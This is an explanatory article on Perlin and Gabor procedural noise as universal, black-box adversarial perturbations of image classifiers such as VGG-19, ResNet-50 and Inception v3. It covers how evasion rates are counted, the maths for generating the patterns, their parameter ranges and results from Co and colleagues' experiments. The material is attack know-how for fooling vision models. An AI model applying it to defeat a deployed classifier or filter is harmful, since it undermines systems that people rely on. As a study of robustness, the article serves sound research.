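# Perlin and Gabor noise as universal adversarial perturbations of image classifiers

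## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and how is its success counted?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err, and it is universal if the same change works on most inputs. Perlin noise and Gabor noise are textures that computer graphics programs generate from a few parameters. In 2018 a group at Imperial College London added such textures faintly to photographs and found that many image classifiers then mislabeled a large share of them.

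*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) begins with a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier gives "tabby" a probability of 0.706 and most of the rest to "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat". When the pattern is added to the photograph, "shower curtain" leads with 0.236 and "tabby" drops to 0.157. A person still sees the cat, and the three cat labels together have a probability of 0.354, more than "shower curtain". But the usual measure counts this as a full error because the top label is wrong. The paper also reports a more lenient measure, which counts an error only when the true label falls out of the top five. This picture would not count as an error by that measure.

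The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much any pixel value may change. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, the budget in this paper, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. Formally, a perturbation s must satisfy ‖s‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖s‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value. The limit is a proxy for whether the picture still shows the same thing, which is harder to check. The proxy is imperfect because, as Co and colleagues acknowledge, coarse patterns tend to be easier to see than fine ones at the same ε. Papers also use different budgets (10, 12 and 16 are all common here), so their percentages are not directly comparable.

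### One image, many images, many models

Most early attacks were input-specific. The attacker takes one photograph and one model and computes a perturbation for that pair, and a new photograph means starting again. Some of these perturbations also fool other models when added to the same photograph, in which case they are transferable. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) generalises in the other direction, across photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the term and gave it a definition with two conditions. For a classifier k and images x from a distribution μ, a perturbation v is universal if

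$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here ξ is the budget and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label has to change. The definition sets no fixed threshold for "most", so universality is a matter of degree. *CaptionFool* (2026), on attacks against image-captioning models, still uses almost the same definition.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described perturbations that are both universal and transferable as "doubly universal". They computed one from the weights of the VGG-19 network and found that it changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks. The Perlin and Gabor patterns are also meant to be doubly universal, but they are not computed from a network. They are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

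### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show which way to change each pixel to increase the error. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns. Each submitted image is a query, and queries cost money and may attract attention. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds or obtains a substitute model, computes a perturbation on it with white-box methods, and then tries that perturbation on the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats transfer attacks separately from attacks that query the target, while Co and colleagues call them "grey-box" because the attacker usually needs training data similar to the target's.

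Black-box attacks also differ in what a query returns. Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities, while decision-based (or hard-label) attacks use only the top label. *GuidedRay* (2026), a decision-based attack, uses no confidence scores, gradients, parameters or training data. Probabilities show partial progress that the top label can hide. If "tabby" falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the last change helped, but an attacker who gets only the top label sees "tabby" both times. Label-only attacks therefore tend to need many queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the number at up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, although NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

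Attacks that get more information from the model are not always stronger in practice. *SoK* (Suya, 2023) studied an intermediate setting where the model returns scores for only its top few labels. The best attack there did worse than existing attacks that use only the label, which suggests that researchers had worked less on that setting.

An attacker can generate a procedural noise pattern and add it to photographs without querying the model. Queries are needed only to check a pattern or tune its parameters. In their main experiment, Co and colleagues tried 1,000 patterns of each kind on every image and read only the top label. For tuning a pattern to one particular image, they let the attacker read probabilities too, because knowing only whether the label is right or wrong gives an optimiser little information.

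### Stripes, and the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold

Procedural patterns range from coarse to fine, and spatial frequency measures how fine they are. For vertical stripes that shade smoothly from dark to light and back, the period is the width of one full cycle in pixels. Stripes of period p on an image N pixels wide make N/p cycles. VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two common networks, take images 224 pixels wide. At that width, stripes with a period of 32 pixels repeat seven times, so their frequency is 7 cycles per image, or 1/32 of a cycle per pixel. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels have a frequency of 28 cycles per image.

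A stripe pattern needs at least one dark and one light pixel per cycle, so its highest possible frequency is half a cycle per pixel, as *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains. This is 112 cycles per image for an image 224 pixels wide, and 149.5 for the 299-pixel images that the network Inception v3 takes. This maximum, called the Nyquist limit, applies to each axis separately. A diagonal pattern can exceed it if frequency is measured as the distance from zero with the horizontal and vertical frequencies combined, as in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026). For example, a one-pixel checkerboard alternates at the limit both across and down, so on an image 224 pixels wide and high its combined frequency is about 158 cycles per image.

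In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to 224-pixel photographs in seven frequency bands, each centred at double the frequency of the last, from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Noise typically harms human recognition most somewhere between 28 and 56 cycles per image, which corresponds to stripes with periods of 4 to 8 pixels.

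Plain stripes can be universal perturbations. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added a single stripe pattern to every image and found that, on various networks, it changed around 40% of predictions at a budget of 10 and around 70% at 20. Their method tunes only the frequency of the stripes, and the only model output it uses is the predicted label.

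Co and colleagues use "high-frequency" to mean that edges follow one another closely in the image, and they say explicitly that this is not the frequency of spectral analysis. The two can differ. For example, hard-edged stripes with a period of 32 pixels have few edges, and their main spectral component is at 7 cycles across the image. But hard edges also require weaker components at 21 cycles, 35 cycles and higher odd multiples of 7, so a pattern that looks coarse may still contain some fine detail.

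### Three rates for three questions

Let X be the set of test images, τ(x) the true label of image x, and arg max f(x) the top label that the model f gives it. The universal evasion rate belongs to one pattern s and is the share of images that the model gets wrong under it:

$$U(s)=\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \arg\max f(x+s)\neq\tau(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

The average sensitivity belongs to one image. It is the share of patterns in a set S under which the model gets that image wrong:

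$$A(x)=\frac{|\{s\in S:\ \arg\max f(x+s)\neq\tau(x)\}|}{|S|}.$$

The input-specific evasion rate is the share of images for which at least one pattern in S works:

$$I(S)=\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \exists\, s\in S,\ \arg\max f(x+s)\neq\tau(x)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Suppose there are ten images and two patterns, and each pattern fools a different five images. Each pattern then has a universal evasion rate of 50%, but the input-specific rate is 100%. The input-specific rate is always at least as high as the best single pattern's rate, and adding patterns to S can never lower it. It therefore means little unless we know how many patterns the attacker was allowed to try. The average of A(x) over all images equals the average of U(s) over all patterns, because both measure the share of image-pattern pairs that end in error. A(x) also shows how the errors are spread across images. An average of 50% could mean that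 every image fails under half of the patterns, or that half of the images fail under every pattern and the rest under none.

### True label or original prediction

These formulas come from the longer of the two founding papers and compare the model's output with the true label. The shorter one, a workshop paper by Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, compares it with what the model predicted before the perturbation:

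$$\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \arg\max f(x)\neq\arg\max f(x+s)\}|}{|X|}.$$

Both papers call the result the "universal evasion rate". In the workshop paper, however, "average sensitivity" is the average of the largest change in any label's probability, and the nearest equivalent of A(x) is called "average evasion".

The two counts differ even for a blank pattern that changes nothing. Inception v3 misclassifies 22.3% of the clean test images, so a blank pattern has an evasion rate of 22.3% if predictions are compared with the true labels, but zero if only changed predictions are counted. A third method excludes images that the model already misclassified. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, uses this method, calls the result the "fooling rate", and cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for it. However, the fooling ratio that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define counts every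 changed label, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

To relate the counts, let e be the model's error rate on clean images. Let a be the share of all images whose predicted label a pattern changes from right to wrong, b the share changed from wrong to right, and c the share changed from one wrong label to another.

| What the rate counts | Formula | Blank pattern, Inception v3 | Used by |
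|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the true label | e + a − b | 22.3% | Co and colleagues, longer paper |
| Changed predictions | a + b + c | 0% | Co and colleagues, workshop paper; Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; Tsuzuku and Sato |
| Losses among correctly classified images | a / (1 − e) | 0% | *SAIPAS* |

The third row is arguably what most readers have in mind when they hear that a pattern "fools" a model on some share of images. A true-label rate does not give it exactly, but it does give a lower bound. The median Perlin pattern in the longer paper has a universal evasion rate of 57.7% on Inception v3. The test set has 5,000 images, so the model gets about 2,885 wrong under the pattern, against 1,115 without it. Even if every one of those 1,115 stayed wrong, the other 1,770 errors must come from the 3,885 images that the model had classified correctly:

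$$\frac{57.7-22.3}{77.7}\approx 46\%.$$

The true figure is higher if the pattern corrects some of the original mistakes, since each correction offsets one more loss in the overall error count. If it corrected all of them, the loss would be 74%, though there is no reason to expect anything close to that. The safe statement is "at least 46% of the correctly classified images", which is noticeably weaker than "57.7% of images".

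### Why random noise is the right comparison

Any disturbance of this size will reduce a classifier's accuracy somewhat, so an evasion rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for an equally large disturbance without structure. Co and colleagues build this baseline by moving each pixel value up or down at random by exactly ε, the largest change allowed. No pattern within that limit can have a larger average magnitude. Smooth stripes with a peak of 16, for instance, have a root-mean-square change of only about 11, compared with 16 for random noise with the same peak. If a procedural pattern has a higher evasion rate than the random noise, the size of the change cannot be the reason.

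On Inception v3, the median random pattern has an evasion rate of 27.0%, and the median Perlin pattern has a rate about twice as high. Most of the 27.0% comes from errors the model already made on clean images. After correcting for these errors, random noise makes the model misclassify at least 6% of the images it had classified correctly, and the Perlin pattern at least 46%.

All 10,000 random patterns that the group tried had success rates between 26.0% and 27.9%, so it hardly matters which one an attacker draws. The draws matter more when the attacker can pick the best pattern for each image. The input-specific rate over the same 10,000 patterns is 46.8%, which is the figure to compare with the input-specific rates of Perlin and Gabor noise, though those come from only 1,000 patterns each.

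The random-noise baseline also has to use the same measure. In the workshop paper, random noise with a budget of 12 changes 13.2% of Inception v3's predictions (again the median). In the longer paper, random noise with a larger budget of 16 raises the model's error rate only 4.7 percentage points above its rate on clean images. The two experiments may differ in other details, but the numbers need not conflict, because many changed predictions go from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one.

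Comparing a pattern with random noise does not control for visibility or isolate which aspect of the pattern causes misclassifications. Random noise spreads its energy about evenly over all spatial frequencies, while stripes concentrate theirs on a few. A difference in their success rates therefore shows that structure matters, but not whether the frequency, the direction or the sharpness of the edges is responsible.

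## How are the noise patterns generated?

The random-noise baseline sets each pixel value independently of its neighbours. Procedural noise is also random, but a short program correlates the values of neighbouring pixels, so the result has hills, stripes or cells of a chosen size. Most of the steps below come from computer graphics, which had used such programs for decades before anyone attacked a classifier with them.

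### What computer graphics wanted from noise

Ken Perlin first used a noise function in 1983 to generate irregular detail, such as that of marble, clouds and sand, that would be tedious to draw by hand. He published the function in 1985. *Implementing Improved Perlin Noise* (2004) describes his aim as a repeatable signal that seems random, has most of its energy near one spatial frequency and looks the same in every direction. The result resembles blurred random noise, with gentle rises and falls.

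*State of the Art in Procedural Noise Functions* (Lagae, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2010) lists the practical requirements for procedural noise. The program should take up a few kilobytes, whereas a stored texture takes megabytes. It should cover any area without seams or repeats, and compute the value at one point without computing the others. Changing a few parameters should produce a family of related patterns.

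The patterns are useful to an attacker mainly because they have few parameters. The Perlin and Gabor patterns of Co and colleagues have four parameters each, while an image for VGG-19 has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values an attack could change separately. The patterns belong to two of the three families of noise in the survey by Lagae and colleagues. Perlin noise interpolates between random values or gradients on a grid, and Gabor noise adds up randomly placed copies of a small pattern. Co and colleagues left out the third family, which computes images in advance and stores them, because of the memory it needs.

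### Perlin noise at a single point

To generate Perlin noise, a program lays a square grid over the image and places a gradient, an arrow of length 1, at each grid point. The noise is zero there and rises in the direction of the arrow.

The directions look random, but they come from two fixed tables. Q is a shuffled list of whole numbers and V is a list of arrows, and the grid point (i, j) gets the arrow

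$$g_{ij}=V\big[\,Q[\,Q[i]+j\,]\,\big].$$

The same grid point therefore always gets the same arrow, which makes the noise repeatable.

To find the noise at some other point (x, y), the program takes the four corners of the surrounding grid square. For each corner it computes the dot product of the arrow with the displacement from the corner to the point, which is the height of a tilted plane passing through that corner. It then blends the four heights, with weights that follow the fade curve

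$$s(t)=6t^5-15t^4+10t^3,$$

where t runs from 0 at one side of the square to 1 at the other.

Suppose the grid spacing is 32 pixels and the pixel is in column 80 and row 40. In grid units its position is (2.5, 1.25), halfway across its square and a quarter of the way down. The arrows in this example are made up, but each has length 1:

| Corner | Arrow | Corner to pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
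| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.75) | 0.75 |
| (3, 2) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.5, −0.75) | −0.9 |

The horizontal weight is s(0.5) = 0.5, so the top two corners blend to 0.375 and the bottom two to −0.075. The vertical weight is s(0.25) ≈ 0.104, and the noise value is

$$0.375+0.104\times(-0.075-0.375)\approx 0.328.$$

With plain linear weights the answer would be about 0.263. The fade curve keeps the value closer to that of the nearer edge.

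Perlin's original curve was 3t² − 2t³. Its slope is zero at both ends, so neighbouring squares join without a kink, but its second derivative, 6 − 12t, is 6 at one end and −6 at the other. The curvature of the noise therefore jumps at the grid lines, which produces a faint visible grid when a renderer uses the noise to make a lit surface look bumpy. In *Improving noise* (2002), Perlin replaced the curve with one that avoids these jumps, and replaced the 256 unevenly spread gradient directions with 12 evenly spread ones. An attack adds the noise directly to pixel values rather than using it to light a surface, so the newer curve probably makes little difference.

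### Octaves and the sine colour map

A single layer of Perlin noise has hills of roughly one size. To get finer detail, the program adds further layers, called octaves, each on a grid half as wide as the one before. Co and colleagues write the sum as

$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\!\left(\frac{2^{\,n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\ \frac{2^{\,n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right),$$

where p is the noise computed above, Ω is the number of octaves, and λx and λy are the horizontal and vertical grid spacings in pixels. If the two spacings differ, the hills are stretched in one direction.

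All octaves have equal weight in this sum. Lagae and colleagues note that Perlin originally halved the weight with each octave, so that the fine layers only roughened the coarse ones. With one octave and a spacing of λ in both directions, the noise has a slope of 1/λ per pixel at a grid point. The next three octaves have slopes of 2/λ, 4/λ and 8/λ there, so four equally weighted octaves can add up to a slope of 15/λ, compared with at most 4/λ if the weights were halved.

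The last step is the sine colour map:

$$G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\,\phi_{\text{sine}}\,S(x,y)\big).$$

The sine function turns the noise into alternating light and dark bands that follow the contour lines of the noise values. In the example above, with φ_sine = 4, a noise value of 0.328 corresponds to 1.31 cycles of the sine and a final value of about 0.92.

Graphics programs also use a sine function to make marble textures. Perlin's marble applies the sine to the horizontal position plus some noise, which produces wavy veins that run in roughly one direction. Co and colleagues apply it to the noise value alone, so their bands curl around the areas of high and low noise values.

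The width of these bands depends on both λ and φ_sine, so a large λ alone does not make the pattern coarse. Near a grid point of one-octave noise, the noise value changes by 1/λ per pixel and the sine completes φ_sine/λ cycles per pixel, so the bands repeat every λ/φ_sine pixels. For example, they repeat every 8 pixels when λ is 32 and φ_sine is 4. The bands are wider around peaks in the noise, where its value changes slowly.

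When φ_sine is more than half of λ, the bands near grid points have a period shorter than the two-pixel minimum that an image can show. The image then shows aliasing in those places, meaning spurious patterns that are coarser than the intended bands. Co and colleagues drew both parameters uniformly, from zero up to the side length of the image. By the formula above, aliasing therefore occurs in three quarters of one-octave draws with equal spacings in both directions. The share would be different if the program rescales the noise before taking the sine, which the formula does not show.

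### Gabor noise

A Gabor kernel is a small patch of stripes that fades out from its centre. Lagae and colleagues define it as the product of a round, bell-shaped Gaussian and a cosine:

$$g(x,y)=K\,e^{-\pi a^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\big[2\pi F_0\,(x\cos\omega_0+y\sin\omega_0)\big].$$

K is the height of the kernel, a is the inverse of its width, F₀ is the frequency of the stripes and ω₀ is the direction in which light and dark alternate. With K = 1, a = 0.1, F₀ = 1/8 and ω₀ = 0, the stripes are vertical and repeat every 8 pixels. The kernel is 1 at the centre. Four pixels to the right, the cosine is −1 and the Gaussian has dropped to 0.60, so the value is −0.60. Eight pixels to the right, the cosine is 1 again, but the Gaussian has dropped to 0.13. The patch therefore has one strong light stripe, a dark stripe on each side, and only faint stripes beyond them.

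The program scatters points at random over the image, puts a copy of the kernel at each point and adds the copies up. In graphics, each copy may have its own weight, width, frequency and direction. Co and colleagues use the same settings for every copy, because separate settings would bring back the large search space they wanted to avoid.

If all kernels point the same way, the result has a grain, like brushed metal. Graphics programs remove the grain by giving each copy a random direction. Co and colleagues instead add a whole number ξ, the isotropy parameter, which sets how many evenly spaced directions the pattern contains:

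$$S(x,y)=\frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\!\left(x-x_i,\ y-y_i;\ \sigma,\lambda,\ \omega+\frac{n\pi}{\xi}\right).$$

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the random points, and σ, λ and ω are the size, stripe period and direction of the kernel. ξ is the number of evenly spaced directions, which are at right angles when ξ = 2 and 15 degrees apart when ξ = 12. All the directions share the same random points, so stripes in every direction overlap around each point.

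Overlapping kernels reinforce one another where their light stripes align and cancel where light stripes fall on dark ones, so raw Gabor noise is strong in some places and almost blank in others. Co and colleagues even out the contrast with Fabrice Neyret and Eric Heitz's 2016 algorithm, which normalises the variance of the noise so that the stripes swing between the minimum and maximum values.

The group also tried swapping the two finishing steps. The sine colour map hid the stripes of the Gabor kernels, and variance normalisation made the Perlin noise images flat, with few edges.

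Lagae and colleagues define noise in computer graphics as a random process whose values follow a bell curve, with most near the middle. The sine and the normalisation move the patterns away from this definition by pushing values towards the extremes. This suits an attacker with a fixed limit per pixel, because a middling value changes a pixel by less than the limit allows.

### The parameters, and some misleading symbols

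In the longer of the two founding papers, Co and colleagues let the parameters vary as follows, where d is the side length of the image in pixels (224 or 299).

| Pattern | Parameter | What it sets | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin | λx, λy | Grid spacing in pixels | Above 0, up to d |
| Perlin | φ_sine | Number of bands per unit of height | Above 0, up to d |
| Perlin | Ω | Number of octaves | 1 to 4 |
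| Gabor | σ | Size of the kernel | Above 0, up to d |
| Gabor | λ | Period of the stripes in pixels | Above 0, up to d |
| Gabor | ω | Direction | 0 to 2π |
| Gabor | ξ | Number of directions | 1 to 12 |

Using more than 4 octaves or 12 directions hardly changed the image. The size of the Gabor kernel's window and the number of random points are fixed at values that let the kernels fill the whole image.

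In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues use a much smaller set of Gabor patterns. Each pattern has a single direction, the window size is 23, σ and λ lie between 1.5 and 9, and ω lies between 0 and π. The smaller range for ω excludes no patterns, because stripes look the same after half a turn. In the longer paper, a uniform draw of λ falls below 9 only 3 or 4% of the time. The results for "random Gabor noise" therefore describe mostly broad stripes in the longer paper and only narrow stripes in the workshop paper.

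The notation can also mislead anyone who tries to rebuild the patterns. In the longer paper, λ is a period and the cosine contains 2π/λ. In the workshop paper, the cosine contains 2πλ and the text calls λ a frequency. But a frequency of 1.5 to 9 cycles per pixel is far above the Nyquist limit, and the same paper links λ to the thickness of the bands, which only makes sense for a period. The sensible reading is a period of 1.5 to 9 pixels, although values below 2 are still too fine for the grid. The group also reports weaker effects for λ below 0.3, which fits neither reading because it is outside the group's own range.

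The symbol σ has a similar problem. Both papers call it the width of the Gaussian but print it where Lagae and colleagues have the inverse width a, so a larger σ in the printed formula makes the kernel narrower. With σ = 1.5, the smallest value in the workshop paper, the Gaussian would fall below a thousandth of its peak one pixel from the centre, leaving a single dot without stripes. The published examples have stripes, so σ must in practice be a width in pixels. According to the longer paper, the kernel comes from OpenCV, an image-processing library, so the program may not use the printed formula.

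The workshop paper also uses κ twice, first for the height of the Gaussian and then for the window size of 23.

### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, added two more patterns from computer graphics. One is simplex noise, a relative of Perlin noise that uses triangles instead of squares. Each point then has three surrounding corners instead of four, and the reduction grows with the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, each point has five surrounding corners instead of sixteen.

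The program finds the right triangle by skewing the coordinates so that the triangular grid becomes a square one. In two dimensions, a point (u, v) moves to

$$u'=u+F(u+v),\qquad v'=v+F(u+v),\qquad F=\frac{\sqrt3-1}{2}\approx 0.366.$$

For example, the point (2, 0.5) moves to about (2.92, 1.42), which is in the square whose first corner is (2, 1). A diagonal cuts the square into two triangles. The point is further along horizontally (0.92) than vertically (0.42), so its triangle has the corners (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The program then undoes the skew and adds up one contribution per corner:

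$$\max(0,\ r^2-d^2)^4\ (g\cdot\Delta).$$

Here g is the corner's gradient, Δ is the displacement from the corner to the point, d is the length of Δ, and r² is a constant, usually 0.5 or 0.6. The first factor falls to zero with distance, so the program doesn't have to interpolate between corners.

Yan and colleagues generated Simplex noise in two, three and four dimensions, with a grid step of 40 pixels for photographs. They chose it partly because Perlin noise has visible directional artefacts, which they suspected might also weaken the attack. This is a conjecture, since artefacts that people can see do not necessarily make the noise less effective against a classifier.

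Their algorithm also has no sine colour map, so its output varies smoothly and has no bands. Their Perlin patterns have a grid spacing of 60 and a φ_sine of 36. According to the printed formula, these values put the bands less than 2 pixels apart near the grid points. A comparison between the two therefore tests the effect of the bands as well as the grid.

To generate Worley noise, the program scatters points at random and gives each pixel a value based on its distance from the nearest point. The values rise away from each point and meet in sharp ridges halfway between neighbouring points, dividing the image into cells. Graphics artists use the function for flagstones, crusty skin, ice and rock. Lagae and colleagues list it as a related method rather than as noise in the strict sense.

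Yan and colleagues used 50 or 100 scattered points. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, 100 points give cells that average about 22 pixels across, and 50 points give cells about 32 pixels across. Their algorithm colours the points pure red, so the pattern is not entirely grey.

### Fitting a pattern to the budget

None of these functions produces values on the scale of the perturbation budget. The sine colour map outputs values between −1 and 1. In Simplex noise, a single corner contributes at most about 0.009 when r² is 0.5. Worley distances are never negative, so adding them without a shift could only brighten an image.

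In the longer paper, Co and colleagues clip the pattern to the range from −ε to ε and then clip the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping cannot amplify the pattern, so a sine pattern would change each pixel by at most one grey level unless it was amplified first. Their description omits this step, and there are at least three plausible ways to do it.

- The program could multiply the pattern by ε. The example point with a value of 0.92 would then change by 14.7 at a budget of 16, and a point with a value of 0.1 by only 1.6. The bands would keep their soft edges.
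- It could multiply by a larger number and let the clipping cut off the peaks, which would give flat-topped bands with steeper edges.
- It could keep only the sign of each value, so that both points would change by the full 16. Every band would then have a hard edge.

The group uses the third option to make its random-noise baseline, but the papers do not say that it applies to Perlin or Gabor noise. The choice affects the perturbation's size as well as its look. A sign-only pattern is as large on average as the baseline, while smooth stripes are smaller. The workshop paper requires the largest change to equal ε, but all three options can meet that condition.

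The group has published example code, procedural-advml. Anyone reproducing the patterns should check how the code normalises the noise, what factor it uses inside the sine, and whether it keeps only the sign at the end.

The formulas also leave colour unspecified, since they give one number for each position and an image stores three. Presumably the program adds the same number to red, green and blue, which would make the pattern grey. The random baseline draws a separate value for each colour, so it would differ from the procedural patterns in colour as well as in structure.

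The last step clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, so the perturbation depends slightly on the photograph. A pixel value of 250 can fall by 16, to 234, but can rise only by 5, so in an overexposed sky the dark bands appear at full strength and the light ones almost disappear.

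## How many images does one untuned pattern fool?

On the network Inception v3, a Perlin pattern with random parameters typically causes errors on a little over half of all photographs, and a Gabor pattern on about half. These figures come from the main experiment of Co and colleagues, who used 5,000 random images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by people into 1,000 categories. They generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns, drawing the parameters uniformly from their full ranges, and 10,000 random-noise patterns as a baseline. They then added every pattern to every image with a budget of 16.

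The targets were VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 (IRv2), and an adversarially trained copy of IRv2 that was somewhat more resistant. The universal evasion rates on Inception v3, measured against the true label, were as follows.

| Rank among patterns of its kind | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
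| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

An attacker who draws a single Perlin pattern therefore has about a three in four chance of an evasion rate above 47%. Some draws fail, though, and the weakest Gabor pattern has an evasion rate only 2.4 percentage points above the network's error rate on clean images, which is lower than for any of the random noise. Gabor patterns also split into a strong group and a weak group much more than Perlin patterns do, most clearly on IRv2.

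Chance explains little of the gap between the three kinds of pattern, because a rate near 58% measured on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The maxima are slightly too high, since choosing the best of 1,000 patterns also selects for luck, but this should add no more than a point or two.

The rates vary a lot between networks. One Perlin pattern, apparently the strongest on Inception v3, has an evasion rate of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 73.2% on Inception v3 and 58.2% on IRv2. After the correction for images that each network already misclassified, the pattern makes the networks misclassify at least 81%, 69%, 65% and 47% of the images they had classified correctly, in the same order.

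Co and colleagues write in their abstract that single patterns fool a model on "up to 90%" of the dataset. This figure includes images that the model already got wrong. If it refers to VGG-19, the most sensitive of the networks, the pattern still makes the model misclassify at least 85% of the images it had classified correctly, so excluding the others changes little. The more important caveat is that 90% is the result for the best of 1,000 patterns on the most sensitive network, so the medians better show what one untuned pattern does.

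### Narrow stripes and a smaller budget

In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues tested 1,000 Gabor patterns with a budget of 12 and stripes that repeat at least every 9 pixels. They again used 5,000 validation images, but counted changed predictions.

| Network | Gabor, 25th percentile | Gabor, median | Gabor, 75th percentile | Random noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 21.0% |
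| ResNet-50 | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 13.2% |

The structured patterns fool far more images than random noise does on all three networks. On Inception v3, the fooling rates for the middle half of the patterns span about 4 percentage points, compared with 13 in the longer paper, probably because the parameters vary over a much narrower range. The median is also lower than the longer paper's 49.1%, but the smaller budget may not be the reason, because the stripes and the counting method also differ.

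ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise. A test with random noise alone would therefore wrongly rank the two networks' robustness to structured patterns.

Co and colleagues also measured the largest change in any label's probability for each image and averaged it over the images. For the median Gabor pattern, this average is 39.1 percentage points on VGG-19, 37.7 on ResNet-50 and 31.8 on Inception v3, compared with 13.9, 19.3 and 11.8 for random noise. The effect is therefore not limited to images where two labels were nearly tied.

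### Trying every pattern on every image

An attacker who can try many patterns on the same image does much better. The next table gives the input-specific evasion rates from the longer paper, over 1,000 patterns each of Perlin and Gabor noise and 10,000 of random noise. The top-five rows use the more lenient measure.

| Network and measure | Clean images | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
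| VGG-19, top label | 29.4% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, top label | 25.9% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Inception v3, top label | 22.3% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| IRv2, top label | 20.1% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% |
| VGG-19, top five | 9.5% | 28.0% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50, top five | 8.4% | 29.5% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Inception v3, top five | 6.3% | 18.0% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| IRv2, top five | 4.5% | 13.2% | 56.3% | 66.4% |

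The images that Inception v3 already misclassified make little difference to its Perlin results. When Co and colleagues left them out, random Perlin patterns still fooled the classifier on 91.6% of the rest.

The networks differ more clearly in the top-five rows. On VGG-19, almost every image has some Perlin pattern that pushes the true label below five others, so the errors are rarely confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of cat. On IRv2, the rate drops from 87.0% for top-one to 66.4% for top-five, so for about a fifth of the images the patterns can push the true label out of first place but not out of the top five.

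### Fragile images and stable images

Images evidently differ a great deal in how easily they fail. If every image had the same independent 57.7% chance of failing on each pattern, ten patterns would break more than 99.9% of the images. Yet on Inception v3, 6.4% of the images survive all 1,000 Perlin patterns, and on IRv2, 13% do.

Co and colleagues plot each image's average sensitivity, which is the share of patterns under which it fails. The distribution has two peaks on every network and for both kinds of noise. Some images fail under almost every pattern, others under almost none, and the rest are spread fairly evenly in between. More robust networks have more images that fail under almost no pattern.

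Some images are in the fragile group only because errors were counted against the true label. The networks misclassify between 20% and 29% of the images without any perturbation, and usually still misclassify them with one. In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues avoided this problem by counting changed predictions instead, and the two peaks remained. The quartiles below show how many of the 1,000 Gabor patterns change the prediction for an image.

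| Network | 25th percentile of images | Median image | 75th percentile of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 18.4% of patterns | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% of patterns | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 0.3% of patterns | 19.8% | 65.6% |

On Inception v3, a quarter of the images keep their label under at least 997 of the 1,000 patterns, while on VGG-19 a quarter lose it under at least 900. On all three networks, random noise practically never changes the prediction for the median image, and about 60% of the images are almost immune to it.

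Perlin and Gabor noise mostly fool a network on the same images. In the longer paper, the correlation between an image's sensitivity to Perlin noise and to Gabor noise is 0.89 to 0.92 on each network. Images that the network already misclassified inflate this number, because it misclassifies them under both noises too.

Neither paper examines what the stable images have in common. One plausible explanation is that the network was already very confident about them, so the same disturbance changes the probabilities less. The workshop data are consistent with this, since for a quarter of the images on Inception v3, the largest change in any label's probability averages 10.6 points or less. But Co and colleagues do not compare sensitivity with original confidence, which would test the explanation directly.

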